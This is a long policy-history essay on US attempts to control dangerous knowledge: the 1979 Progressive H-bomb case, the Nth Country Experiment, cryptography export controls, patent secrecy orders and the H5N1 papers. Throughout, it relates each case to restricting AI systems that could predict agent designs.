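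He then compared the two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would damage freedom of the press, which a later court could repair, but wrongly allowing publication "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which nobody could repair. He called this the disparity of risk, and concluded that the article was like news of troop movements in wartime. The Pentagon Papers were different, he said, because they were historical and because no specific law had authorised an order against them, while the Atomic Energy Act authorised one here. He added that the danger would have justified an injunction even without the Act.

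The comparison leaves out how likely each mistake was. If a judge weighs a repairable harm against an irreparable one and ignores the odds, the irreparable one always outweighs the other, and a frightening enough subject would justify censoring almost anything. Stewart included the word "surely" to prevent this. Warren did formally find that publication would cause direct and immediate damage, but only by speeding up other countries' weapons programmes, and elsewhere in his findings he wrote merely that the article "could" do so.

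Warren believed he was the first American judge to restrain a publication in this way. Before issuing the injunction, he offered the parties mediation by two weapons scientists, two people from the news media and a respected lawyer or retired judge, who would report back in ten days. The Federation of American Scientists had suggested settling out of court, warning that similar disputes could arise over other technologies, such as recombinant DNA. The parties did not agree to mediate, and the injunction took effect that day.

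### The secret turns up elsewhere

Over the next few months the defendants looked for proof that the information was already public. A researcher for the ACLU found two weapons reports from the 1950s on the open shelves of the library at Los Alamos, the laboratory that built the first atomic bombs. The government had declassified them by mistake. Both sides agreed that one of the reports revealed the three ideas that the government called the essential secret of the hydrogen bomb. The *Milwaukee Sentinel* and *Fusion* magazine had also printed guesses about some of these ideas.

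Warren (1979) refused to lift the injunction in a second opinion under the same title, issued on 15 June. He ruled that the government's mistake had not put the reports in the public domain, and said that nobody could tell whether foreign agents had read them. He distinguished the newspaper and magazine articles, which mentioned many ideas that might matter, from a text that specified the ones that do. He relied on an earlier ruling that readers discount a reporter's guess but believe an official in a position to know.

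By that reasoning, the lawsuit itself had done some damage. Morland was a reporter making educated guesses, and his readers would have had little reason to trust him until senior officials said in public court papers that his description was essentially correct. DeVolpi and colleagues complained about this in a letter to Senator John Glenn, because neither they nor anyone else could have deduced from public information that Morland was right. The Department of Energy classified their letter, but the *Daily Californian*, a student newspaper at Berkeley, printed it.

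The case ended because of another amateur, Charles Hansen, a computer programmer in California. He had run a contest to design a hydrogen bomb from public sources, to be won by the first entrant whose design the government classified. In August he sent Senator Charles Percy a long letter with his own design, to show how much an outsider could deduce. He had not seen Morland's article, but he had a copy of the physicists' letter to Glenn. The lawsuit may therefore have helped him, which makes his own letter imperfect evidence of independent rediscovery.

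The Department of Energy classified Hansen's letter too and got an order to stop the *Daily Californian* from publishing it, but on 16 September a different newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed it. Days earlier, the Court of Appeals for the Seventh Circuit had heard the *Progressive* case, and the government had argued that the First Amendment does not protect technical information. The government then dropped the case, saying that Hansen's letter had revealed the secret. The court's ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979) is a single word, "dismissed", dated 1 October. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in November, and a year after the case ended the Justice Department announced that it would not prosecute anyone.

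No higher court decided whether Congress can make a private person's deductions secret. Parker (2009) writes in *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.) (1979)* that Warren's opinion still provides precedent for judges in later secrecy cases. Those judges may find it persuasive, but a trial judge's preliminary order does not bind other courts. DeVolpi and colleagues suspect that the outcome suited the government, which escaped a case it was losing and kept its reading of the Act intact.

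### The Nth Country Experiment

In 1979 the court had only the experts' opinions about what an outsider could work out. In the 1960s the Lawrence Radiation Laboratory, a government weapons laboratory in California, had tried to find out by experiment. It hired physicists with new doctorates and no experience of weapons work, and asked them to design an atomic bomb. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Nth Country Experiment* (2019) dates the project from May 1964 to April 1967. American analysts had begun to use "Nth countries" for the next countries to get nuclear weapons after France became the fourth in 1960.

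The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute in Washington that collects declassified documents, has published most of what is known about the project. David Dobson and David Pipkorn started it. Robert Selden joined in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. The laboratory expected the work to take one year. It took three, but the team worked part-time and spent about three person-years on it.

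The team could use only published literature and unclassified computing and technical help, and had to avoid contact with secret material. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing, because a raised eyebrow might have revealed that they were on the right track. The laboratory gave them security clearances anyway, since the born-secret rule would cover any weapon design they worked out.

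The team believed its design was credible and would work without a test explosion. Dobson recalled that James Frank, a senior weapons designer at the laboratory, told them afterwards that the bomb would have been "on the same order of magnitude as Hiroshima". The State Department called the design workable in a notice.

The historian Alex Wellerstein doubts that the experiment shows as much as people claim. In *Re-examining the The Nth Country Experiment (1967)* (2012), he pointed out that censors had removed the verdict from the released report. In the passages that remain, the laboratory's own calculations disagree with two of the team's numbers, and the reviewers call the team's confidence in the size of the explosion unwarranted. He concluded that there was no evidence of success apart from Frank's remark. A document the National Security Archive released later weakens that conclusion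 a little. When Frank introduced the team's briefings to other agencies, he said that the experiment had succeeded and that its success was not secret. But both statements come from Frank, and the details of what he counted as success are still classified.

Even if the design would have worked, building the bomb would also have required nuclear material. The laboratory's report estimated that the plants to make it would cost about $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff. The physicists weren't typical. Frank placed them in the top quarter of American physics PhDs and doubted that any three physicists could have done the same. They also knew from the start that such a bomb was possible, and had twenty years of postwar publications to read. They said they saw no way to design a credible hydrogen bomb without testing, so the experiment is weak evidence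 about Morland's subject.

It does support the defendants' general point that a few able people can reconstruct a lot of secret work from open sources. It also suggests that secrecy might delay such a team by a few years at most. Warren might have answered that even a delay of a few years is worthwhile.

The Department of Energy still withholds the experiment's bibliography, which lists the public books and papers the team read. The government is therefore treating a selection of open publications as secret, as it claimed in 1979 that it could.

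### What changes when a predictor does the compiling

Like Morland, a predictor has no clearance and no stolen documents, and it would get much of its value from picking out the relevant public facts and combining them correctly. If it did this for a nuclear weapon, the government's 1979 argument would apply directly. For the design of AI agents, the government would have no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act and would have to fall back on Warren's view that the danger alone can justify an injunction.

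A court order against a predictor would also work differently in practice:

| Fact | The 1979 injunction | A similar order against a predictor's operator |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A manuscript that the editors sent to the government | An answer that officials may never see |
| Decision | A judge, 27 days after the manuscript arrived | A judge, probably long after the customer has read the answer |
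| Reach | The magazine, its editors, Morland and their agents | The operator, but not a rival company |
| Forbidden act | Disclosing the Restricted Data in one article | Giving a certain kind of answer, however the customer words the question |
| End | The government gives up after a newspaper prints similar material | The order loses its purpose once another predictor gives the same answer |
| Capacity | One article | As many answers as the wording of the order can describe |

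Morland could not tell which of his guesses were right, which limited the value of his article until the government confirmed it. A predictor would attach a probability to each guess. Suppose researchers have published twenty ideas for making agents plan further ahead, and nobody knows which work. If a predictor gives one idea a probability of 0.9 and the others less than 0.1, its user learns something that none of the published papers contains. In Warren's terms, the prediction turns speculation into something closer to an authoritative description. How close depends on the predictor's record, because a user who has seen its confident answers fail will treat this one as another guess.

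A refusal can also reveal information. If the predictor's guardrail lets it answer questions about nineteen of the ideas but blocks the twentieth, the user can guess which one to try. The laboratory in California guarded against this problem by putting everything in writing, and the government ran into it when it sued *The Progressive*. A guardrail could hide the signal by also refusing some harmless questions, but then people who ask those questions wouldn't get answers.

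The defence's argument also changes if the predictor can work out results that no one has published. Such a result isn't public in the ordinary sense, but anyone with access to the predictor could get it in minutes, whereas the Nth Country team needed three years. If information that outsiders can easily derive can't be secret, then selling access to a strong predictor would make everything it can answer public at once. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to restrict access to the predictor, because blocking one answer wouldn't stop the next customer from asking the same question.

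The case was hard because Morland also had a right to speak. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) conclude that the First Amendment probably protects text that a person uses a language model to write, but does not give the model speech rights of its own. A customer who wanted to publish a predictor's answer would then be in much the same position as Morland. Mark and Scher also think that a law classifying AI research would count as a prior restraint in court, and that the government would have to show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. That would be difficult for a single design insight, because someone would still have to build the agent, and the agent would have to do harm.

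## Cryptography export controls, 1977 to 2000

In the years around the *Progressive* case, the US government also tried to control cryptography, the mathematics of scrambling messages so that only the intended reader can understand them. Congress had never made codes secret from their creation, so officials relied on patent law, research grants, requests to scientists and weapons export rules. They kept most of these controls until January 2000. Knowledge about codes resembles knowledge about AI agents in that anyone with a computer can use it, without needing a material such as uranium.

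The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own, wanted the controls most. According to *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment* (Pierce, 1984), the agency feared that private researchers might expose weaknesses in American codes, or alert a foreign government to flaws in a code that the NSA was already reading.

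### A warning letter and a conference

In November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published a way for two strangers to agree on a secret key even if an eavesdropper hears everything they say. In July 1977, their publisher, the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), received a letter from a member named Joseph Meyer. He warned that publishing and presenting such papers could violate the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the rules on exporting weapons, and expose authors to prosecution. Meyer gave only his home address, but he turned out to work for the National Security Agency (NSA). *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications* (Wallerstein, 1982) reports that the agency's director, Admiral Bobby Inman, denied any attempt to suppress research and cited a Senate committee's finding that Meyer had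 acted on his own.

The IEEE went ahead with its symposium at Cornell University in October. Professors presented some of their graduate students' papers so that the universities would support the presenters if the government prosecuted, but the government took no action. In an internal history declassified in 2009, the NSA acknowledged that Diffie and Hellman had worked without access to secrets but said it had still regarded their technique as classified.

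Inman first wanted a law modelled on the Atomic Energy Act. The proposal was "dead on arrival", according to a *Stanford Magazine* passage that a reader quoted in Schneier on Security's *The NSA's Efforts to Ban Cryptographic Research in the 1970s* (2014). Justice Department lawyers concluded in an internal memorandum that using the export rules to stop cryptographers from publishing would be an unconstitutional prior restraint. The memorandum was not binding, but it meant that officials who threatened an academic author could expect to lose in court.

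### Secrecy orders on patent applications

A patent gives an inventor exclusive rights in return for a public description from which a skilled person could make the invention. The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 lets the government suspend this exchange. Patent Office examiners compare each application with a list of sensitive fields and show the matches to defence agencies. If the head of an agency believes publication would harm national security, the Patent Office must issue a secrecy order. The order withholds the patent and forbids the inventor to disclose the invention. Violations are punishable by a $10,000 fine and two years in prison.

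The Act applies to inventions that the government neither owns nor paid for, so it covers some inventions that ordinary classification does not. In peacetime an agency must renew each order every year, but it can do so indefinitely. Nestor (2026), in *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete*, notes that inventors can petition against an order and then appeal to the Secretary of Commerce, though they may not know why their application was chosen. The current list of sensitive fields is secret, but the government released the 1971 list, which included solar generators and inflatable boats.

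In October 1977 the University of Wisconsin at Milwaukee applied, through an affiliated foundation, for a patent on an encryption device invented by George Davida, a computer scientist there. Six months later a secrecy order arrived, with no reasons and no end date. Three engineers in Seattle, who planned to sell a cheap voice scrambler, also received one.

The government lifted both orders within months under publicity and political pressure. It lifted Davida's in June 1978. The foundation never filed a formal petition, according to *Letter from Howard W. Bremer to Reagan Scurlock* (Bremer, 1978), and the university's administrators seem to have got the order lifted themselves. The Seattle engineers went to the journal *Science*, and Senator Warren Magnuson asked for a hearing on their behalf. Reason's *Data Privacy* recounts that the NSA then decided the dangers were "less severe than originally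 perceived", and the order ended on 11 October. One of the inventors, Carl Nicolai, later claimed $2.5 million, but the Army refused because the order had ended before his patent was ready to issue.

Most secrecy orders don't look like these. In hearings published by the House Committee on Government Operations as *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1981), officials gave figures for fiscal 1979. The Patent Office received 107,409 applications that year and showed 4,829 to the defence agencies, and 243 secrecy orders followed. Of the 243 applications placed under orders, 200 already carried security markings when they arrived. The other 43 orders were on unmarked applications, or about one for every 2,500 applications received.

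The House Committee on Government Operations' report *The Government's Classification of Private Ideas* (1980) found that no court had ever reviewed whether a secrecy order was justified. Inventors had filed only 29 claims for compensation with the Defense Department since 1945, about one for every thousand orders. The committee called the right to compensation "more illusory than real".

At the end of fiscal 2024, 6,471 secrecy orders were in force, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*, which reproduces Patent Office figures. Agencies imposed 356 new orders that year, up from 125 the year before, and none of the 356 were on private inventors. Hansen (2026), a patent attorney, gives a later total of 6,543 in *Your patent sucks*, with 18 new orders on private inventors in fiscal 2025. His figures come from a video rather than an official table, but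 they fit the trend.

The House committee's report also gives an example of what these orders protect. During the Second World War the Navy developed a copper-based paint that let ships stay at sea for 18 months, instead of docking every six months, with almost no loss of speed. In 1950 a Navy lawyer testified that he could give anyone a barrel of the paint and challenge them to copy it in any reasonable time. He still wanted a secrecy order on the patent application, because it was "a book which tells the complete story". The description was more dangerous than the paint, and in the same way, publishing a paragraph that explains why an AI agent works could be more dangerous than renting out the agent.

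The Act has a large gap, though, because it applies only to people who seek a patent, and they may have published already. US law lets inventors disclose an invention up to a year before they file, and Nestor argues that a 2013 change in patent law widened the exceptions that allow early disclosure, so more secrecy orders now come too late. In 1987 the Army obtained an order on a method for proving one's identity without revealing a password, but the Israeli inventors had already lectured on it abroad, and the government soon withdrew the order. A company that sold a predictor's answers about agent design, or kept them as trade secrets, would have no reason to apply for a patent.

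### Asking scientists to show their papers first

The government had more influence over researchers who wanted its money. In 1980 Inman wrote to the National Science Foundation, which funds much of American basic research, about grant proposals from Leonard Adleman and Ronald Rivest. He said that publishing the likely results would seriously harm national security, and suggested that the two apply to the NSA for money instead. The Foundation approved Adleman's grant that December on the condition that he report any result that might need classification and hold back publication for up to sixty days while officials reviewed it. Rivest's university, the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), objected to this wording. It already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA when it sent them to other experts for comment. Rivest got his grant in September 1981, after the two sides agreed on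 different wording.

Meanwhile the Public Cryptography Study Group, made up of mathematicians, computer scientists, university administrators and the NSA's chief lawyer, looked for a general solution. It considered compulsory review of all cryptography papers and rejected it, partly because its members had no security clearances and couldn't judge how much secrecy the country needed. In 1981 it recommended a voluntary system in which authors would send manuscripts to the NSA when they submitted them to a journal. The NSA would reply promptly and explain any requested change as far as it could. An author who disagreed could ask for a second opinion from five people, two chosen by the NSA's director and three by the President's science adviser, but would not have to follow either the NSA's request or the second opinion.

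Davida was the only member of the group to vote against the voluntary scheme. He doubted that anyone could separate basic research from knowledge that applies directly to real systems, and he feared that the scheme would lead to a compulsory one.

Wallerstein reports that by 1982 the NSA had handled about 46 papers and found a problem in two, which it resolved with the authors. The agency still worried that a "blockbuster" paper, one reporting a radical breakthrough, might slip through, and that this would become more likely as more people entered the field. Pierce judged in 1984 that the system had failed and proposed a law authorising limited compulsory review.

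In 1989, the NSA asked Xerox not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle, a former student of Hellman's, on new ciphers he had designed at the company. Xerox, a large government contractor, complied, but the request failed because someone who had reviewed the paper gave a copy to John Gilmore, a programmer and activist, who posted it on the internet.

Wallerstein thought the arrangement would be hard to copy in other fields. Cryptography then had a few dozen researchers, most of whom knew each other, and fewer than 100 papers a year. The reviewing agency used cryptography every day and could tell what mattered. Very few papers caused trouble. AI research has none of these features. The agents in Chen and colleagues' experiments wrote up about 35 training methods for every paper the NSA had reviewed by 1982. Voluntary review also depends on authors wanting good relations with the government, and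 a predictor's customers may not want them.

### Why a book could leave the country and a disk could not

By the 1980s the government had largely stopped trying to control academic papers, but it still controlled software. The US Munitions List, which sets out what the arms export rules cover, included cryptographic software that could keep information secret, alongside tanks and missiles. Exporting it required a licence from the State Department, which relied on the NSA for technical advice. A wilful violation could bring ten years in prison and a fine of $1 million.

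In practice, most export decisions depended on the length of the encryption key, a string of bits. A key of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible values, and an attacker who knows the encryption method can try them all. From 1992 the government gave quick approval to mass-market software with 40-bit keys, which have about 1.1 trillion possible values. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), the government's standard cipher for unclassified data, used 56-bit keys, which take 65,536 times as much work to search. American companies therefore sold weaker versions of their software abroad than at home. In August 1995 a French computer scientist, Damien Doligez, used idle office computers to find a 40-bit key from the export version of the Netscape browser in eight days.

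The arms rules also had an exclusion for published material, which covered the contents of books in shops and libraries. The State Department applied it to "technical data" but not to cryptographic software, which it classed as a munition in its own right. In 1994 the engineer Phil Karn tested this distinction by asking whether he could export *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed the source code (the human-readable form of a program) for several ciphers at the back. The department replied that the book was in the public domain and needed no licence. Karn then asked about a floppy disk containing the same code, and the department ruled that the disk was a munition.

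Officials reasoned that each program on the disk sat in its own file, ready for a computer to convert into working software, which saved work for anyone who wanted to build encryption into a product. Karn sued, and in March 1996 Judge Charles Richey in Washington ruled against him. Richey held that Congress had barred courts from reviewing what belongs on the Munitions List, and that the government was regulating what the disk could do rather than the ideas on it. An appeals court sent the case back the next year because the rules had changed, and it never ruled on Karn's claim.

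The government's distinction had some logic. Typing hundreds of lines of code without a mistake takes hours, and a restriction can be worth having even if it only slows people down. But the work was trivial for foreign governments, the adversaries the rules were meant to stop. The difference has since shrunk because AI systems can now write a working program from a clear prose description. A rule that restricted code but not explanations would therefore leave most of a design insight unprotected.

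The three kinds of control compare as follows:

| Fact | Secrecy order | Voluntary review | Munitions licence for software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A patent application that a defence agency thinks harmful | An author sends in a manuscript | Encryption software is about to go abroad |
| Decision | The head of an agency, before the patent issues | The NSA, usually before publication | The State Department with NSA advice, before export |
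| Reach | The inventor and others who know of the invention | Nobody who declines to take part | Anyone exporting from the United States |
| Forbidden act | Disclosing the invention | None | Exporting the code in electronic form without a licence |
| End | The agency lifts the order or does not renew it | The author publishes | The department grants a licence or the rules change |
| Capacity | 107,409 applications screened in a year, 243 orders | About 46 papers by 1982 | One request at a time |

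### The investigation of Phil Zimmermann

In early 1991 a US Senate bill included a clause urging communications companies to ensure that the government could obtain the readable text of messages. Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, worried that strong encryption would soon be illegal, so he hurried to finish Pretty Good Privacy (PGP), a program for encrypting email. He gave it away that June. A friend posted it on American computer networks, and people in other countries soon had copies.

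Customs agents questioned Zimmermann in 1993, and a federal grand jury in California examined whether he had exported a munition without a licence. Zimmermann had not sent PGP to anyone abroad, and the law was unclear on whether putting a file on an American server that foreigners could reach counted as an export. Prosecutors closed the case in January 1996 without charges or an explanation.

The investigation put Zimmermann under threat of prison for nearly three years and probably discouraged other programmers, but it didn't slow PGP down. In 1995 MIT Press published the complete source code as a book, in type that a scanner could read easily. Two years later volunteers in Europe scanned and proofread thousands of printed pages of a newer version, and produced a working program from code that had left the United States only on paper. They used the distinction in Karn's case between printed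 and electronic code to get around the export rules.

### Is source code speech?

Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics graduate student at Berkeley, designed a cipher called Snuffle that converted a hash function, a program that computes a short fingerprint of a file, into an encryption program. The arms rules did not cover ordinary hash functions, so Snuffle made the rules look arbitrary. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and the department classified it as a munition. He sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group. Officials made clear only after he sued that his academic paper about Snuffle, unlike the code, needed no licence.

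Judge Marilyn Hall Patel ruled for Bernstein three times. In April 1996 she held that source code is speech, comparing it to mathematics and music, which also use notations that only trained people can read. In December she held that the State Department's licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. Under Supreme Court decisions on film censorship, officials who license speech must decide within a short fixed time and must go to court quickly to forbid something. The State Department had no binding deadline, and an applicant could not get a judge to review its decision. In August 1997 she held that the rules that had replaced the State Department's were also unconstitutional.

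In May 1999 a panel of the Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit agreed with her by two votes to one. The majority limited its ruling to source code and to rules that gave officials so much discretion. It stressed that cryptographers use source code to explain their ideas to each other precisely. The dissenting judge thought people mostly use code to operate computers, so a licensing rule for code was not aimed at expression.

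This opinion has no legal force because the appeals court withdrew it in September 1999, when it voted to rehear the case before a larger group of judges. The government relaxed the rules before the rehearing, and the appeals court sent the case back to Patel's court, which dismissed a renewed challenge in 2003. Patel's own opinions survive, but like Warren's opinion in the *Progressive* case, they don't bind other courts.

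The case of Peter Junger, a law professor in Cleveland, set a more lasting precedent. He wanted to post encryption programs on his website for a course on computers and the law. In 1997 officials told him that he could export a chapter of his textbook on paper but would need a licence for the electronic version, because it contained a program. A trial judge ruled against him in 1998, reasoning that encryption code is a functional device, much like the hardware that does the same job. In April 2000 the Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit reversed the ruling. It held that source code is "an expressive means for the exchange of information and ideas about computer ...", so the First Amendment protects it.

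That holding remains binding in the four states of the Sixth Circuit, but the court did not strike down the export rules. It said the government may regulate code for what it does if the rule serves an important interest and restricts no more speech than necessary, and that the government must show the harm is real. It then returned the case to the trial judge because the rules had just changed. The ruling leaves room for both sides of the 2026 argument over AI models. EFF cites the 1990s cases for the principle that code is speech, while Hoefer (2026), in *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, treats the policy debates that followed as having settled that governments can control intangible code.

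A predictor's answer about agent design would often be ordinary prose, which would make the functional argument harder for the government to use.

### The rule changes of 1996 and 2000

In November 1996 President Clinton ordered commercial encryption off the Munitions List and put it under the Commerce Department, which regulates exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. The new rules took effect at the end of December. They let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to build "key recovery" systems, which would keep a spare key that police could obtain with legal authority. Few customers wanted products with key recovery, particularly outside the United States.

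The change of department relaxed the controls less than might have been expected. Under the new rules, the exemption for published material did not cover encryption software in electronic form. Posting code on the internet counted as an export unless the owner took precautions to keep foreigners from downloading it, which resolved the question raised in Zimmermann's case unfavorably for people like him. Printed books remained exempt. In his order, Clinton justified the distinction by saying that the government controlled software because of its "functional capacity" and not because of any information in it.

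The government relaxed the controls in stages. In September 1998 it let companies export 56-bit products generally after a one-time review, and allowed stronger ones for banks, insurers and some other businesses. A year later it announced much broader changes, which it published in January 2000. Companies could now sell retail encryption products with keys of any length to almost any customer abroad after one technical review. People could post source code publicly without review if they emailed the government a copy or the web address. Controls remained on sales to embargoed countries and on some sales to foreign governments.

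### Courts, commerce and foreign competitors

No court forced the government to relax the controls. When the White House announced the change in September 1999, the Ninth Circuit panel's decision for Bernstein was on hold while the government sought a rehearing, and Karn and Junger had both lost at trial. But the lawsuits probably do explain why the change also let academics post code on websites. Software companies mainly needed permission to sell finished products, and few of them were lobbying on behalf of academics. The new rule gave Bernstein and Junger most of what they had sued for, shortly before two appeals courts were due to rule. The government had good reason to do this if it feared a binding defeat.

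Companies had far more influence over the timing. Banks and online shops needed strong encryption, and American firms were selling foreign customers a product that a hobbyist could break. In July 1998 EFF showed that even 56-bit keys were too short by building a machine, for less than $250,000, that found a DES key in 56 hours. That machine could have tried every 40-bit key in about twelve seconds. By 1999 a bill to free encryption exports had 258 sponsors in the House of Representatives, well over half the members. The Clinton administration may have preferred to write its own rule, with reviews and reports, before Congress passed one without them.

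Foreign products made the controls look pointless as well as expensive. In June 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 countries outside the United States, at least 167 of which used strong ciphers. But foreign availability alone did not end the controls. Surveys had found hundreds of foreign products several years earlier. Clinton's 1996 order said that exports could harm national security even where comparable products existed elsewhere, and that courts could not examine the question without revealing secrets. Strong encryption built into every American browser would hinder an eavesdropping agency far more than a few products that almost nobody used. Officials therefore had a defensible reason to keep the controls even after the knowledge was public, because they were trying to delay its widespread use.

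The controls' main success was keeping strong encryption out of much of the ordinary software that people used abroad through the 1990s. They did not stop any serious adversary from learning cryptography. They also weakened security years later. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the old weak export ciphers, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

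Commercial pressure would probably affect a predictor in a similar way. A company whose foreign rivals sold the same design answers would lobby against a restriction, and its case would get stronger each month the rivals stayed in business. That pressure would come more slowly if only one or two companies could build such a system.

### How long it took outsiders to rediscover two secrets

Secret agencies had already made some of the discoveries they tried to hold back. In two cases, the dates of both the secret and the public discovery are known, so we can measure how long each secret lasted before someone else found it.

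The first secret is public-key cryptography. For most of history, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to share a key beforehand. In 1969 James Ellis of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, began to doubt that this was necessary. He had read an anonymous wartime report from Bell Telephone Laboratories, which suggested that the person receiving a phone call could add noise to the line and subtract it afterwards. The sender would need no secret, because the receiver would do part of the scrambling. In January 1970 Ellis wrote a paper proving that written messages could in principle also be encrypted without a shared key, but he couldn't find a practical method.

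Clifford Cocks, a young mathematician, joined GCHQ in September 1973. A colleague described Ellis's problem to him, and he solved it in about half an hour. His method depends on the fact that multiplying two large primes is easy while recovering them from the product is hard. It is nearly the same as RSA, which Rivest, Adi Shamir and Adleman found at MIT in 1977. In January 1974 another GCHQ mathematician, Malcolm Williamson, found the method that Diffie and Hellman published in 1976.

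In Williamson's method, two people, Ann and Ben, openly agree on a prime number, say 23, and a base, say 5. Ann picks a secret number, 3, and sends the remainder when 5³ is divided by 23, which is 10. Ben picks 4 and sends the remainder of 5⁴, which is also 4. Ann raises Ben's number to her secret power and gets 4³ = 64, which leaves a remainder of 18. Ben raises Ann's number to his and gets 10⁴ = 10,000, which also leaves 18. Both now have the number 18, which neither of them sent. An eavesdropper who saw 23, 5, 10 and 4 would have to work out a secret power, which is easy here but infeasible for well-chosen numbers hundreds of digits long.

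GCHQ made little use of these ideas, partly because the computers of the time were too slow, and kept them secret until December 1997. By then public-key cryptography was protecting purchases on the web.

The second secret is differential cryptanalysis, a way of breaking ciphers. Many ciphers mix the key into a message by comparing the two bit by bit and writing 1 wherever they differ. Take two messages, 1010 and 0110, which differ in their first two places. Mixing the key 0011 into each gives 1001 and 0101, which still differ in only the first two places. Because the key doesn't affect the difference, an attacker who has many pairs of messages encrypted with a chosen difference can follow it through the cipher without knowing the key. The cipher's substitution tables then scramble the difference, but some output differences appear more often than others and reveal parts of the key.

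Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published differential cryptanalysis in 1990. The attack could break a simplified eight-round version of DES on a personal computer in minutes, but the full sixteen-round version was surprisingly resistant, and almost any change to its substitution tables made it weaker. In 1994 Don Coppersmith, who had worked on DES at IBM, explained that the IBM team had known about the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. IBM kept its reasons secret after discussions with the NSA, because publishing them would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers.

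| Idea | Secret discovery | Public discovery | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption without a shared secret is possible | Ellis, January 1970 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 7 years |
| A practical method based on prime factors | Cocks, November 1973 | Rivest, Shamir and Adleman, April 1977 | About 3½ years |
| Agreeing on a key in public | Williamson, January 1974 | Diffie and Hellman, November 1976 | Nearly 3 years |
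| Differential cryptanalysis | IBM, by 1974 | Biham and Shamir, 1990 | About 16 years |

These gaps come from a biased sample, because the table includes only secrets that outsiders eventually found and the original discoverers then admitted to. It would omit a discovery that an agency made in 1974 and nobody has repeated since, so the typical secret may last longer than these did. But the number of people working publicly on codes grew enormously after 1976, which would tend to shorten the gaps for later discoveries.

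DES also shows that publishing a design does not necessarily reveal the insight behind it. The government published the substitution tables in the 1970s without disclosing why they were chosen, and for years researchers suspected that the NSA had planted a weakness in them. A predictor could likewise recommend a design without explaining it. People could use the design at once but might take years to understand why it worked, so withholding the explanation would slow improvements to the design more than its use.

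Cocks found a practical method in half an hour, after his colleagues had looked for one for more than three years. He had studied number theory, and he started with Ellis's proof that a solution existed. His success suggests that disclosing only the existence of a solution can matter. A predictor that assigned a high probability to the existence of some simple method for building a more capable agent would give its user the same kind of information. The value of that information depends on who receives it, since Ellis's other colleagues had the same proof and did not find a method.

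## The H5N1 transmissibility papers and the research rules that followed

In late 2011 two groups of virologists tried to publish experiments on bird flu, and the US government asked them to leave out the details others would need to repeat the work. The government had paid for the experiments, which gave it more leverage over these scientists than it had over most of the cryptographers of the 1970s. Both papers still appeared in 2012 with the details included, and American officials have since focused on which experiments scientists may do with public money.

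### What the two groups showed

H5N1 is a strain of influenza that spreads easily among birds and rarely infects people, but often kills those it does infect. The World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths by February 2013, according to the Congressional Research Service report *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*. The true death rate may be lower, because doctors can miss mild cases. Nearly all the confirmed patients caught the virus from poultry. Before 2011, nobody knew whether H5N1 could ever come to spread easily between people.

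Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin–Madison led separate projects, both with money from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), to find out whether H5N1 could become able to spread through the air between mammals. Each group altered the virus and found that the altered version could spread this way between ferrets, which flu researchers use as a stand-in for people. The results showed that H5N1 had the potential to adapt to mammals, which made a human pandemic look more plausible. They did not show that either altered virus would spread among humans, which nobody could safely test.

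Gain-of-function experiments give a microbe a new or stronger ability. Much of this research is harmless, but these two projects also counted as dual-use research of concern, meaning research whose results others could directly misuse to cause serious harm.

Fouchier announced his result at a conference in Malta in September 2011. According to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), he told the audience that someone had persuaded him to do something "really, really stupid", and the talk caught the attention of counter-terrorism officials in Europe and the United States. He sent his paper to the American journal *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to the British journal *Nature*, so each paper had to leave the country where its author worked.

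### The call for redaction and its reversal

The US government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) to review both drafts. The board has up to 25 voting members from fields such as microbiology, public health, law enforcement and national security. On 20 December 2011 NIH announced the board's recommendation that the journals print the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would allow someone to replicate the experiments. The board wanted governments to know that H5N1 could become a pandemic virus, but it did not want the papers to show how to make one.

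The Department of Health and Human Services adopted this advice, but neither the department nor the board could order the journals to follow it. Under National Security Decision Directive 189, a presidential directive, the results of government-funded fundamental research should be open, and classification is the only proper way to restrict them. Classification would have been very awkward here because Fouchier's laboratory and draft were in the Netherlands, and the foreign health officials who most needed the results did not hold American security clearances.

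In January 2012 leading flu researchers agreed to pause experiments of this kind while governments and scientists discussed them. Experts including Fouchier and Kawaoka met at the WHO's invitation in Geneva on 16 and 17 February. The group called for full publication once officials had reviewed the safety questions and prepared an explanation for the public. It also extended the moratorium, which lasted until January 2013. *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication*, from CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that two participants did not support full publication. They were Paul Keim, who chaired the American board, and Anthony Fauci, whose institute had paid for the research.

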